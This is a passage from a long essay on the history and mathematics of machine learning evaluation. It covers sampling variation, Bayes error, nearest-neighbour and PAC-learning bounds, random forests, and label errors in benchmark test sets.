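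His caution suggests that researchers neglected sampling variation partly because each laboratory had its own characters, scanner and definition of success. Mendon-Plasek writes that a program that did well on one data set would do poorly on another, sometimes because the same feature indicated opposite answers in the two. A confidence interval describes what would happen with more data from the *same* source, which was often not what a builder most needed to know. Highleyman saw this too. Orr and Kang quote his complaint that many published works were "ambiguous as to the quality or sources of their data", and he offered his own cards only as an incomplete and temporary standard.

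The split hurt the builders. They could estimate how hard a new problem was only in hindsight, and some that looked easy took years. Theorists could have told them something about how many samples a problem needed.

### The statistical wing

Some pattern recognition researchers studied samples closely from the start. In 1951 and 1952, before Selfridge and Dinneen published on A's and O's, the statisticians Evelyn Fix and Joseph Hodges wrote two reports for the US Air Force on classification without assumptions about the distributions. The second was about performance in small samples. Both reports went out of print. Agrawala's collection for engineers, *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), reprinted them along with Fisher's iris paper and nine papers on sample size, number of features and error rates.

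The volume opens with Kanal's survey of pattern recognition from 1968 to 1974. He counted more than 500 journal articles on the subject in the English-language engineering literature alone. Before 1968, he wrote, theorists had mainly produced classification algorithms. Since then they had given more attention to designing and analyzing experiments. He judged the work on sample size and error estimation "perhaps the most useful research" in statistical pattern recognition during those years.

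In one of the reprinted papers, Donald Foley (1972) examined how misleading it is to test a classifier on its own training data. For two classes with normal distributions, he found that the training error is an extremely biased estimate of the error on new cases when there are fewer than three samples per class for each feature. Munson's Fortran reader had 36 samples of each character, and each of its units had 85 weights. The setting differs from Foley's, but by his threshold the reader's training accuracy would have been a very poor guide to its accuracy on new characters.

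Kanal also reported a result by W. Rogers and T. Wagner on the leave-one-out method, in which the experimenter removes one example, trains on the rest, tests on the one removed, and repeats this for every example. For a nearest-neighbour classifier and n examples, the variance of the resulting error estimate is less than

5/(4n) + 3/n^(3/2)

whatever the distribution of the data. With 100 examples the bound gives a standard deviation of at most 12.4 percentage points, and with 1,000 examples 3.7 points. These are cautious limits, and the real variation may be much smaller. They hold for finite samples, though, and Kanal noted that researchers could use such results to compare classifiers by means of confidence intervals.

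Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell estimated the Bayes error itself. For each unlabelled test case, their method finds the k nearest neighbours among the training examples and records the share that belongs to the minority class. If 8 out of 10 neighbours belong to class 1 and 2 to class 2, it records 0.2. The average over many such cases has an expected value below the Bayes error, and a related calculation gives an upper bound. Because the test cases need no labels, the method saves money and avoids labelling errors, which Kanal mentions had occurred in some medical applications. Researchers who did this were measuring how noisy their problem was, whereas Friedman's explanation is that researchers in the field took low noise for granted.

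The charge of neglect is therefore unfair to this part of the field. Friedman must have known some of its work, since Agrawala's collection includes two papers that he co-wrote in the 1970s. His complaint was about people he met later, at a neural network conference. He had also worked in the 1960s with particle physicists who, he told N. I. Fisher, "didn't do much hypothesis testing" and mostly explored their data with plots and histograms.

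Even so, statistical research had a limited effect on what people built. According to Agrawala's preface, the early approaches to character recognition relied on ad hoc techniques and made no use of the theoretical advances, and it was still rarely clear which approach to take for a practical problem.

### Learning concepts from perfect examples

While pattern recognition developed in engineering departments, researchers in artificial intelligence worked on programs that learned symbolic concepts. Many of these programs assumed that every example was correct. Patrick Winston's program, described in his 1970 MIT thesis, learned what an arch is from a short series of block constructions chosen by a teacher. The most useful were "near misses", which failed to be arches for only one reason. If the teacher showed two upright blocks that touched each other, with a third on top, and said that this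 was not an arch, the program added a rule that the uprights must not touch. Because it needed only one example to add a rule, a single mislabeled example would have given it a false one.

Tom Mitchell's version spaces, from the late 1970s, made the logic explicit. The program keeps every rule in its language that agrees with all the examples so far. Suppose objects are red or blue and round or square, and the true concept is "red":

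1. A red round object is an example of the concept. Four rules survive: "anything", "red", "round", and "red and round".
2. A blue round object is not an example. This eliminates "anything" and "round".
3. A red square object is an example. This eliminates "red and round", and only "red" remains.

Three examples determine the rule with certainty, and there is no standard error to report. But if the teacher mislabels the blue round object in step 2, the program permanently discards "red". Step 3 then leaves only "anything", and a correctly labelled blue square would eliminate that too, leaving the program with no rules. Mitchell knew about this weakness and proposed also keeping rules that disagreed with one or two examples.

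This research fits Friedman's description very well, except that the problems were free of noise only because the researchers chose to make them so. Sampling variation also means little when a teacher picks the most instructive examples, because nobody has drawn a sample.

Ross Quinlan examined what happens when the assumption fails. His program ID3 learned decision trees, which classify a case by a series of questions about its attributes. He had first developed it on chess endgames, where every label is certain. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), he replaced some of the values in such data at random, and the program grew large trees to account for the errors. To prevent this, Quinlan built in a chi-squared test, a standard significance test for whether two classifications are related. The program could then use an attribute only if the test rejected, with high confidence, the hypothesis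 that the attribute was irrelevant to the class.

He also found that cleaning up the training data can do harm. If the attributes will contain many errors when people use the tree, it is better to train on attributes with similar errors, so that the program learns which attributes are still reliable.

### Speech and sonar

Neural networks became popular again in the mid-1980s, when researchers found practical ways to train networks with "hidden" units between the inputs and the outputs. Two well-known studies from these years share an author but treated their samples very differently.

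In *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (1987), Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to take seven letters of text at a time and output the sound of the middle one. The training text was 1,024 words transcribed from a child's informal speech. After 50 passes through this text, the network's best guess was right for 95% of its sounds. On a further 439 words from the same speaker, the best guess was right for 78% of the sounds.

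They gave these as single figures, without standard errors. The omission hardly matters for the test result. Even if all the letters in a word were right or wrong together, the standard error from 439 words would be about 2 points, much smaller than the 17-point drop from training to test. The training sample is a larger source of uncertainty. One child's conversation is a single sample of English speech, and the figures don't measure how different the network would have been after learning from another child.

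Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network Trained to Classify Sonar Targets*, had only 208 sonar echoes, 111 from a metal cylinder and 97 from rocks, each described by 60 numbers. They divided the echoes at random into 13 groups of 16, then trained on 12 groups and tested on the other, using each group in turn as the test set. They ran each case ten times with different starting weights. Networks with 12 hidden units classified 99.8% of the training echoes and 84.7% of the test echoes correctly, and the paper reported a standard deviation of 5.7 points for the test figure.

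Gorman and Sejnowski noticed that a few of the divisions gave poor results, probably because the test group contained echoes from angles that were rare in the training data. They then divided the echoes a second way, into two halves of 104 with all the angles represented in both. Test accuracy rose to 90.4%, with a standard deviation of only 1.8 points over ten runs. As with Bledsoe and Browning's five pairings, this standard deviation doesn't include sampling variation, because all ten runs used the same two halves and differed only in their starting weights. A test set of 104 echoes gives a standard error of 2.9 points, not counting any variation from the choice of training echoes.

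Because the researchers reported the variation, readers can judge the claims. A nearest-neighbour classifier got 82.7% of the echoes right, only two percentage points less than the networks in the first experiment. With 208 echoes, that difference is weak evidence that the networks were better. Neural network researchers could be careful about samples when they had few examples and an uncertain result, as statisticians would have been.

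### Counting papers

Individual studies can't show what was normal. Comparisons became easier from 1987, when David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, began collecting data sets for other researchers to use. Most were small tables. Hardt and Recht recount that by 1995 people were complaining about the collection's effect on research. At a machine learning conference that year, Lorenza Saitta attacked the "dull papers" it encouraged, which proposed slight variations of known algorithms and reported small but significant improvements. So at least some authors in that part of machine learning were reporting significance.

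Neural network research was further behind in testing its algorithms. Prechelt (1995), in *Some Notes on Neural Learning Algorithm Benchmarking*, complained that researchers often tested new algorithms poorly, and asked them to use several problems, avoid errors that invalidate results, describe their experiments fully, and make their results comparable with those of others. *A Quantitative Study of Experimental Evaluations of Neural Network Learning Algorithms* (Prechelt, 1996) examined 190 articles from 1993 and 1994. Of these, 29% did not test their algorithm on any realistic or real problem, only 8% had results for more than one problem with real data, and a third made no quantitative comparison with an earlier algorithm.

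These counts concern the sampling of problems, which the standard error of a test result does not take into account. Someone who proposes a general learning algorithm wants to know how well it will do on untried problems, and the problems in the article are the sample. If the article includes only one real problem, the sample size is one, however many examples that problem contains. Low noise does not justify using so small a sample, because an algorithm can do very well on one low-noise problem and badly on the next.

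Arthur Flexer's survey *Statistical Evaluation of Neural Network Experiments* (1996) found that only 3 of 43 experimental papers in leading journals had used a separate data set to adjust the algorithm's settings, according to a 1997 summary by the computer scientist Steven Salzberg. The other 40 either did not explain how the settings were chosen or had chosen them after using the test set. In the second case, the reported error rate is likely to be too low, because the chosen settings happened to suit those test cases.

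Both surveys cover the years when Friedman attended NIPS, and they support his memory of the researchers' habits. They give weaker support to his explanation that most problems were nearly free of noise. Very low error rates on real data could have shown this, but more than a quarter of the articles Prechelt surveyed used no realistic data.

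## What changes mathematically when the Bayes error is near zero?

Friedman told N. I. Fisher that fitting the training data as well as possible is right when there is no noise. This part of his explanation is mathematical, and anyone can check it without knowing which problems researchers chose. If R* = 0, the best rule gives the correct label to every input that turns up. Those inputs include the training examples, so the best rule makes no training errors, and a researcher can discard any candidate that makes even one.

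When the labels are noisy, even the best rule can make errors on the training set, so a single error does not disqualify a rule. Suppose the Bayes error R* is 0.2 and the training set has 100 examples. The best rule gets about 20 of them wrong, with a standard deviation of 4. No rule has a true error rate below 20%, so if a rule gets only 5 wrong, its low training error is largely due to chance features of the sample.

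The zero-noise argument works only if one of the candidate rules is perfect. It also doesn't help in choosing among several rules that all fit the data perfectly.

### What memorising costs

In the earlier example with 10% label noise, the nearest-neighbour rule's perfect fit raised the error from 10% to 18%. Cover and Hart proved the general result for two classes. With unlimited training data, the error rate of the nearest-neighbour rule, R_NN, satisfies

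R* ≤ R_NN ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The proof starts from the fact that as the data grow, the nearest neighbour of a new case gets so close that both have practically the same probability η of belonging to class 1. The rule errs if their labels differ, which happens with probability 2η(1 − η) because the labels are independent. Let r be the smaller of η and 1 − η. The best possible answer errs with probability r, and the nearest neighbour errs with probability 2r(1 − r), which is at least r because r is at most one half. This gives the lower limit. Averaged over all inputs, the nearest neighbour's error is 2E[r] − 2E[r²]. The average of r is R*, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so the error cannot exceed 2R* − 2R*².

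| Bayes error R* | Upper limit for the nearest neighbour | Largest possible penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The penalty can be largest when the Bayes error is 25%. The nearest-neighbour rule reaches the upper limit when the noise is the same everywhere. If half of all cases are certain and the other half are coin tosses, the Bayes error is again 25%, but the nearest-neighbour rule also errs on 25% of cases, because every rule errs on half of the coin tosses. The penalty therefore depends on where the noise is as well as how much there is. It also depends on the method, since random forests and large neural networks can fit their training data exactly and still predict well.

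Cover and Hart summed up the factor of two by saying that the nearest neighbour contains half the classification information in an infinite sample. Their proof placed conditions on the distribution of the data, but Devroye (1981) showed in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination* that these were unnecessary. With more than two classes, the upper limit is slightly higher but never more than 2R*.

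Real samples are finite and may be too small for the error to be near its limit. As 37steps points out, the space of possible inputs is almost empty unless each class has several times as many training examples as there are features. In an informal test, people misread 15.7% of Highleyman's characters. If the Bayes error was about the same, the nearest-neighbour rule would have erred on at most 31.4% with unlimited training examples. The SRI team measured 47.5%, so at least 16 points of that error would have come from having too few examples.

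### How many examples are enough?

Computer scientists built their own theory of learning in the 1980s, starting with noiseless problems. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, wanted to explain how people and machines could acquire skills that nobody had programmed. One of his examples, and nearly the same one Friedman chose 28 years later, was recognising familiar objects "such as tables", which people can do without being able to say what algorithm they use.

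In Valiant's model, examples arrive at random from an unknown distribution and every label is correct. The learner must find, in feasible computing time, a rule that will probably misclassify only a small share of new cases. Researchers later called this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. The word "probably" allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, so the definition of success accounts for sampling variation even though the labels have no noise.

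Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, illustrate the idea with a customs official learning to recognise smugglers by sight. During training the official searches every traveller, so the labels are certain. The official may accept a rule that is wrong for up to 20% of travellers, so the tolerance ε is 0.2. The official wants to be 98% sure that one training period will produce such a rule, so the permitted chance of failure, δ, is 0.02.

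They also give a short proof of how many examples are enough. Suppose there are N candidate rules, one of them perfect, and the researcher picks any rule that fits all n training examples.

1. A rule whose true error is above ε fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits all n with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn).
2. There are fewer than N such bad rules, so the probability that any of them fits all n examples is less than N·e^(−εn).
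3. This is no more than δ if n is at least (1/ε) ln(N/δ).

With 2²⁰ rules, or about a million, ln(N/δ) is 16.9 at 95% confidence. To get the error below 1%, the researcher needs about 1,700 examples.

If no candidate is perfect, the researcher can only pick the one with the fewest training errors and hope that it is nearly as good as the best of them. The usual calculation relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from its expected value. For a single rule, the probability that the training error differs from the true error by more than ε/2 is at most 2e^(−nε²/2). If the difference is within ε/2 for all N rules, the chosen rule is at most ε worse than the best one: its own score may be up to ε/2 too good, and the best rule's score up to ε/2 too bad. For this to hold with probability 1 − δ, it is enough that

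n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2N/δ)

For the same million rules, 95% confidence and a margin of 1%, that means about 350,000 examples, roughly 200 times as many as before.

| Permitted error, or distance from the best rule | Some rule is perfect | No rule is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 3,500 |
| 1% | 1,700 | 350,000 |
| 0.1% | 17,000 | 35 million |

In the middle column, the error the researcher can guarantee shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as much data. In the last column, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the same improvement takes a hundred times as much data.

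The square root comes from the standard error. If the best rule errs on a quarter of all cases, its training error varies from sample to sample with a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75 / n), so a slightly worse rule will often score better by chance. If the best rule is perfect, its training error is zero in every sample, and a single mistake is enough to rule out a worse rule.

All these numbers are upper bounds. They are sufficient whatever the distribution of the data, and a particular problem may need far fewer.

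### How near is near zero?

Few real problems are noiseless, so it matters how quickly the advantage disappears as noise increases. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) settled this for the worst case, apart from constant factors. The result also covers classes with infinitely many rules. For these, ln N is infinite, so theorists use the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d instead. This is the size of the largest set of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is three.

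Let L* be the error rate of the best rule in the class, and write c for d + ln(1/δ). With probability at least 1 − δ, their learner's error exceeds L* by at most a constant times

√(L*·c/n) + c/n

No learner can guarantee a smaller excess for every class and distribution, except by improving the constant. The proven constant is 700 million, so the formula can't be used to calculate how many examples to collect, but it does show how the excess depends on L* and n. If L* = 0, only the fast term c/n remains. The square-root term is larger than c/n once L* exceeds c/n.

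Whether the Bayes error counts as "near zero" therefore depends on the sample size. If c = 20 and we ignore the constant, c/n is 0.2% with 10,000 examples. If the best rule errs on 0.1% of cases, its error is below c/n, and the problem behaves almost as if it were noiseless. With a million examples, c/n is only 0.002%, and the square-root term for the same rule is seven times as large as c/n. Researchers with small samples can ignore a little noise because their other errors are larger. With large samples, noise accounts for most of the remaining excess error, although that excess is tiny.

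Fitting the training data perfectly also does not guarantee the best rate. Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning*, explain that in noiseless problems, an arbitrary rule that fits all the training data can have an error larger than the optimum by a factor of about ln(n/d). A majority vote among three such rules reaches the optimal rate, because the vote misclassifies a new case only when at least two of the rules do.

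### Noise that matters little, and clean labels that don't help

The two columns of the table compare a perfect rule with no perfect rule, which is not the same as comparing clean labels with noisy ones. Angluin and Laird studied labels that are wrong at random with probability η, where η is the same for every input and less than one half. One wrong label can defeat the simple procedure, as it could Mitchell's version spaces, but they showed that picking the rule with the fewest disagreements still works. A rule that differs from the true one on a share ε of cases disagrees with the noisy labels at the rate

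η + ε(1 − 2η)

while the true rule disagrees at the rate η, so the true rule will have the fewest disagreements if the sample is large enough.

Suppose a rival to the true rule is wrong on 5% of cases. With clean labels, 59 examples give a 95% chance of seeing it make a mistake. Now suppose that 20% of labels are wrong. Only the cases where the two rules differ can separate them, and in those cases the label agrees with the true rule 80% of the time. With seven such cases, the true rule has a 97% chance of matching most of the labels. It takes about 140 examples to collect seven such cases, which is a bit more than twice the 59 needed with clean labels. If the rival is wrong on only 0.5% of cases, both sample sizes rise tenfold. So even with noisy labels, the number of examples grows with 1/ε, where ε is the rival's error rate, and not with 1/ε². Laird proved this in general in 1987.

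If the labels in the disputed cases favour the better rule only 51% of the time, the researcher needs about 6,800 of those cases to be 95% sure of picking it. Noise like this produces the slow rate, and two well-known conditions exclude it to different degrees. Under Massart noise, η(x) stays at least a fixed distance from one half for every input. Under Tsybakov noise, η(x) can come close to one half, but only for a small share of inputs. If the best possible rule is among the candidates, the first condition gives a rate of about 1/n, and the second gives a rate between 1/√n and 1/n, depending on how small the share is. *Error Exponent in Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024) similarly shows that, under added assumptions, the chance of failure can fall as quickly with n as it does when a perfect rule exists.

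Learning theorists soon moved beyond clean labels. Kearns and Schapire, in *Efficient Distribution-Free Learning of Probabilistic Concepts*, studied problems such as weather prediction, in which the same measurements can be followed by rain or by sunshine. In 1992 David Haussler used statistical decision theory, which Chow had used for reading characters, to extend Valiant's model to any joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) credits this model to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. Theorists call learning in this model "agnostic" and learning under Valiant's original assumption, that some candidate is perfect, "realizable".

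The Bayes error can also be zero in an agnostic problem, if each input's label is fixed by a rule that need not be among the candidates. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, with problems like medical imaging in mind. A detailed scan may settle whether an abnormality is present, though the rule for reading it may be too complicated for the chosen class. Friedman's chairs and tables fit this description well.

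Suppose a huge collection of inputs has fixed labels, 51% of them 1 and 49% of them 0, in no simple pattern, and a machine can answer only "always 1" or "always 0". There is no noise, but finding out which label is more common still takes as many examples as testing a coin for a slight bias. Being 95% sure takes about 6,800 examples. If the split is 50.5 to 49.5, it takes about 27,000, so halving the gap quadruples the sample, just as it does with noise. The machine could also memorise the labels it has seen, but this helps only when the same inputs appear again.

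Ben-David and Ruth Urner proved in 2014 that such problems can need on the order of 1/ε² examples when two candidate rules can differ on an unlimited number of inputs, as with straight lines in a plane. If two rules can differ on at most K inputs, memorising restores the fast rate. Ben-David and colleagues reduced the number of examples needed in that case from about K/ε to about K^(1/3)/ε for simple classes.

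This weakens Friedman's argument. The human brain shows that some rule can tell chairs from tables. To get the fast rate, a researcher in 1990 also needed the network to be able to represent that rule, or one almost as good. If it could not, a complicated pattern would have been indistinguishable from noise.

### Poor probabilities, good answers

Friedman gave a different reason why pattern recognition might be easier than the problems statisticians were used to. In the 1990s most classifiers worked by estimating the probability of each class and choosing the likelier one. Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, showed that very bad estimates can still give good classifications, because all that counts is whether the estimate is on the correct side of one half. If f is the true probability of class 1 at some input, the error rate there is

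error of the best answer + |2f − 1| × (chance that the estimate is on the wrong side of ½)

Suppose f = 0.8, so that even the best answer is wrong 20% of the time. One method's estimates average 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.05 across training samples. Another method's estimates average 0.8, which is correct, but have a standard deviation of 0.2. The two are about equally bad at estimating the probability, with expected squared errors of 0.0425 and 0.04. If the estimates follow a normal curve, the first method's estimate falls below 0.5, and so gives the wrong answer, about 2% of the time, which adds 1.4 points to its error rate. The second method's does so about 7% of the time, which adds 4 points. The first method is therefore better for someone who only wants the right answer, although a statistician who wants to know the probability has no reason to prefer it.

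When noise is low, f is close to 0 or 1, so an estimate of it can be off by almost 0.5 and still give the correct classification. Sampling variation still matters because it can push an estimate across the 0.5 threshold. In Friedman's analysis, it generally matters more for classification than a consistent bias does.

He tested this in a simulation with no noise. Each case had 20 inputs, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and belonged to class 1 if the first input was at least one half. The other 19 were irrelevant. He classified new cases by a vote of the K nearest training examples and looked for the K with the lowest error, averaging over 20 training samples of each size.

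| Training examples | Squared error of the estimated probability | Classification error | Best K for classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.165 | 16.5% | 57 |
| 800 | 0.120 | 6.0% | 417 |
| 12,800 | 0.083 | 1.3% | 7,953 |

Even with the best K for estimating probabilities, the estimates became only about twice as good, while the classification error fell by more than 90%. With 12,800 examples, more than half of the training set voted on every new case. In 20 dimensions even the nearest examples are far away, and many of them belong to the other class. But the correct class usually has a slight majority, and a vote among many examples detects it reliably.

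These results don't fit well with what Friedman said in 2012. K = 1 fits the training data perfectly, but it was not the best choice at any sample size, even though the Bayes error was zero. When thousands of examples vote, a training example's own label has almost no influence, so the best of these rules must have misclassified some training examples near the boundary. The argument for discarding every rule that makes a training error does not apply here, because none of these rules was perfect.

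Friedman warned that he had designed the example to be simple and that it might not represent many real problems. The example also relied on the two classes being equally common. When he made class 1 three times as common, the lowest error with 12,800 examples was 10.5%, because averaging over large neighbourhoods pulled the estimates towards three quarters instead of one half. Correcting for this reduced the error to 1.6%. *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition* finds significant shortcomings in several ways of splitting classification error into bias and variance, including Friedman's, but his simulated error rates do not depend on which split is used.

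### Sampling variation without noise

Valiant's paper gives a simple example of how a sample can mislead even without noise. An urn holds a great many marbles of ten types, and anyone can see a marble's type, but a small sample may still miss some types. By Valiant's bound, drawing about 2,900 marbles is enough to be 99% sure that the types in the sample make up at least 99% of the urn. If every marble were of a different type, we could learn little about the rest from any small sample.

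In an earlier example, two researchers drew different points, all correctly labelled, and got different thresholds. We can calculate how much such thresholds vary and compare the result with a standard error. Suppose again that inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that those above an unknown point θ belong to class 1. After n examples, any threshold between the highest example of class 0 and the lowest example of class 1 fits the data perfectly, and the natural choice is the midpoint.

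If θ is not too close to either end, its distances to the nearest example on the left and on the right each average about 1/n. The midpoint is off by half the difference between them, so the rule errs on a share of new cases that averages about

1/(2n)

With n = 100 examples, the average error is about 1/(2n), or 0.5%. The standard deviation of the error from one sample to another is about the same size, and about one sample in twenty gives a rule that errs on more than 1.5% of cases. If two researchers each draw 100 examples, their rules will disagree on about 0.75% of new cases on average.

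Sampling variation shrinks much faster here than in most problems statisticians faced. Four times as many examples cut it to a quarter, but only halve the standard error of an average. The example also shows how cautious the general bounds are. For a million evenly spaced thresholds, the earlier formula gave 1,700 examples for an error below 1% with 95% confidence, but about 150 are enough with the midpoint rule.

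Fitting the training data perfectly works very well when the candidate rules are few and simple and one of them is right. In Friedman's simulation, a researcher could have tried a threshold on each of the 20 inputs and kept one that fitted all 100 training examples. An irrelevant input has practically no chance of fitting every label, so this method would have found the right input and erred on about 0.5% of new cases, whereas the best nearest-neighbour vote erred on 16.5%.

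With many inputs and few restrictions on the rule, a researcher may learn almost nothing from a perfect fit. Ten yes-or-no attributes have 1,024 possible combinations. After seeing the correct labels of 100 of them, a researcher who allows every possible rule is left with 2⁹²⁴ rules that fit perfectly. For any combination not yet seen, exactly half of these rules give one label and half give the other.

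Ordinary classifiers can have the same problem. A perceptron trained to tell A from B on Highleyman's cards would have a weight for each of the 144 cells, and Bledsoe's 40 training writers supplied 80 of these letters. If no image is a weighted sum of the others, any labelling of the 80, even a random one, has a set of weights that fits it perfectly. If a new image is not a weighted sum of the training images either, some perfect fits will classify it as an A and others as a B. Breiman later used the name "Rashomon effect" for many different models fitting about equally well. The perceptron stops training at the first perfect fit, so the order of the training cards can decide how it classifies the next letter.

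## Which problems had little noise, and what happened in those that had much?

If Friedman's explanation is right, elaborate methods should have cut errors sharply in low-noise problems such as reading digits, but only a little in noisy ones such as predicting disease. A table that Breiman published in 2001 allows a first check. It compares single decision trees with random forests, a method he had recently developed. A forest is a group of trees, often a hundred, each grown partly at random. For example, the program may consider only a few randomly picked attributes at each question. The trees then vote on each new case.

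Breiman ran both methods on ten data sets. The five smallest had no separate test set, so he held out a random tenth of the cases, trained on the rest, and averaged the errors over 100 repetitions. For the other five, the table below counts only the training cases.

| Data set | Cases | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 43,500 | 0.062% | 0.007% | 89% |
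| Letters | 15,000 | 12.4% | 3.4% | 73% |
| Digits | 7,291 | 17.1% | 6.2% | 64% |
| Satellite | 4,435 | 14.8% | 8.6% | 42% |
| DNA | 2,000 | 6.2% | 3.9% | 37% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 25.3% | 24.2% | 4% |
| Breast cancer | 699 | 5.9% | 2.9% | 51% |
| Soybean | 683 | 8.6% | 5.7% | 34% |
| Ionosphere | 351 | 11.2% | 5.5% | 51% |
| Glass | 214 | 30.4% | 22.0% | 28% |

Friedman would expect the contrast between the digits and diabetes results. The forest removed almost two thirds of the tree's errors on digits, but on the diabetes data it improved accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, which means it classified about eight more of the 768 people correctly.

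The diabetes set is also much smaller than the digit set, but this probably doesn't explain the contrast, because the forest halved the error on two sets that are smaller still. The ionosphere data, which are radar echoes, have fewer than half as many cases as the diabetes data, and the breast cancer data have slightly fewer cases than the diabetes data. Medical problems vary in how noisy they are. The breast cancer problem is to tell whether a tumour is malignant from features of its cells, which nearly settle the answer. The diabetes problem is to forecast who will develop the disease within a few years, and eight measurements leave much of that uncertain.

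Nobody knows the Bayes error of the diabetes data. Of the 768 people, 268 had diabetes, so always predicting "no" would give an error rate of 35%. The tree and the forest both had error rates of about 25%. This suggests that these measurements don't allow much better predictions, but the two methods are related and could have missed the same pattern.

Noise also makes improvements look smaller in a table like this one. If the Bayes error for diabetes were 22%, the tree's avoidable error would be 3.3 points and the forest's 2.2, so the forest would have removed a third of the avoidable error. That is about as good as its result on the soybean data, but the table shows a gain of only 4%.

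The table has no large, noisy data set. All five sets with more than 1,000 cases had an error below 9%, so we can't tell from them how a forest would do with plenty of data and a weak signal.

Breiman's consulting work in the 1970s included one problem of each kind. For the US Environmental Protection Agency, he used a compound's mass spectrum, a record of the fragments it breaks into, to predict whether the compound contained chlorine. A decision tree trained on 25,000 compounds was right 95% of the time. He also tried to predict the next day's ozone level in Los Angeles from more than 450 weather variables, but the false alarm rate was too high for the predictions to be useful. He had only five years of training data, about 1,800 days, so it is again hard to tell how much of the failure was due to noise and how much to a shortage of examples. Breiman regretted that he couldn't retry the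 project with modern tools, so he evidently didn't blame noise alone.

### How low was the noise in digits and pictures?

The digits in the table came from ZIP codes on American mail. In 1991, Jane Bromley and Eduard Säckinger of AT&T estimated that people misread about 2.5% of them. The error rate of Breiman's forest was more than twice as high. He also cites error rates of 5.1% for a neural network designed for these digits and 4.1% for a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin. All three methods still made mistakes that people avoided, so there was room for better algorithms, as Friedman said.

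The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assembled a larger collection of 223,000 digits by more than 2,000 writers for a competition in 1992. Yali Amit and Donald Geman trained a method similar to a random forest on 100,000 such digits and tested it on 50,000. It misclassified 0.7%, which Breiman called "close to the limits of human error". Real data are likely to get about as close to Friedman's description as a Bayes error below 1%. Highleyman's coarse characters, of which people misread 15.7%, were much further from it.

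A test error also includes the mistakes of whoever labelled the test set. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched for such mistakes in ten widely used collections. They proceeded in four steps:

1. They obtained a classifier's probabilities for each example without having trained it on that example.
2. From these probabilities they estimated how often each true class carried each label, and so how many labels were probably wrong.
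3. They flagged that many examples, starting with those where the classifier most strongly preferred another label.
4. They showed flagged examples to five paid workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

About half of the flagged labels turned out to be wrong. These are some of the results:

| Test set | Task | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.15% |
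| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, ten classes | 0.54% |
| IMDB | Positive or negative film reviews | 2.90% |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw | Quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average over all ten was at least 3.3%. The real rates are probably higher, because the workers saw only the examples that the classifier had flagged.

Label noise was tiny for digits, though it came to matter as machines improved. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) cites a network from 2013 that misclassified 0.21% of the MNIST test digits, which is 21 mistakes in a test set with at least 15 wrong labels.

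ImageNet fits Friedman's description less well, but its 5.83% rate of wrong labels is not an estimate of the Bayes error. Workers agreed on a different label for only about half of the 2,916 images counted as mislabeled. In 597 cases they saw both the original object and the suggested one, so either label was correct, though only one was accepted in the test.

Wrong labels can also be predictable. If labellers called every tiger a cheetah, a machine could learn to do the same, and the Bayes error measured against those labels would still be zero. Northcutt and colleagues found signs of this in mislabelled images, where large networks matched the original labels better than small networks did, but matched the corrected labels worse. Correcting the labels didn't change how the networks ranked on the whole test set, but on ImageNet the smaller ResNet-18 would have overtaken the larger ResNet-50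 on the corrected labels if the share of mislabelled images had increased by 6%.

### Estimating the Bayes error from disagreement

If several people label the same picture, their disagreement indicates how uncertain the label is. Ishida and colleagues turned this into an estimate of the Bayes error for two classes. Let cᵢ be the share of labellers who put case i in class 1. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ min(cᵢ, 1 − cᵢ)

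If 45 people say that a picture shows an animal and five say it doesn't, that picture contributes 0.1. The method doesn't require a classifier or the pictures themselves, so a hospital could use it without releasing patient data.

They applied it to Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey images of clothing, after paying people to label the test images again. The task was to tell tops, coats and dresses from everything else. The estimated Bayes error was 3.5%, and an ordinary neural network had an error rate of 3.9% when scored against labels drawn at random from the new ones. People rarely confuse a coat with a shoe, but shrinking the original colour photographs to 28 × 28 pixels had made them much less clear and so created noise.

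On CIFAR-10 the method gave the impossible result described in the first section, an estimate above the test error of an existing network. Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had overfitted the test set. They tested it on a version of the set without images that duplicated training images, and then on an entirely new set, but its error stayed below the estimate. The better explanation was that two groups of labellers had done different tasks. The original labels began as search terms for full-sized pictures, whereas the people whose disagreement was used to calculate the estimate saw only shrunken versions. When the researchers scored the network against the second group's labels, its error was about equal to the estimate or slightly above it.

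The estimate also depends on the number of labellers. With one, it is always zero because there can be no disagreement. The method underestimates noise most in the noisiest cases. With three labellers, a case whose two labels are equally likely contributes 0.25 on average when it should contribute 0.5, while a case where one label has a true probability of 0.9 contributes 0.09, close to the correct 0.1.

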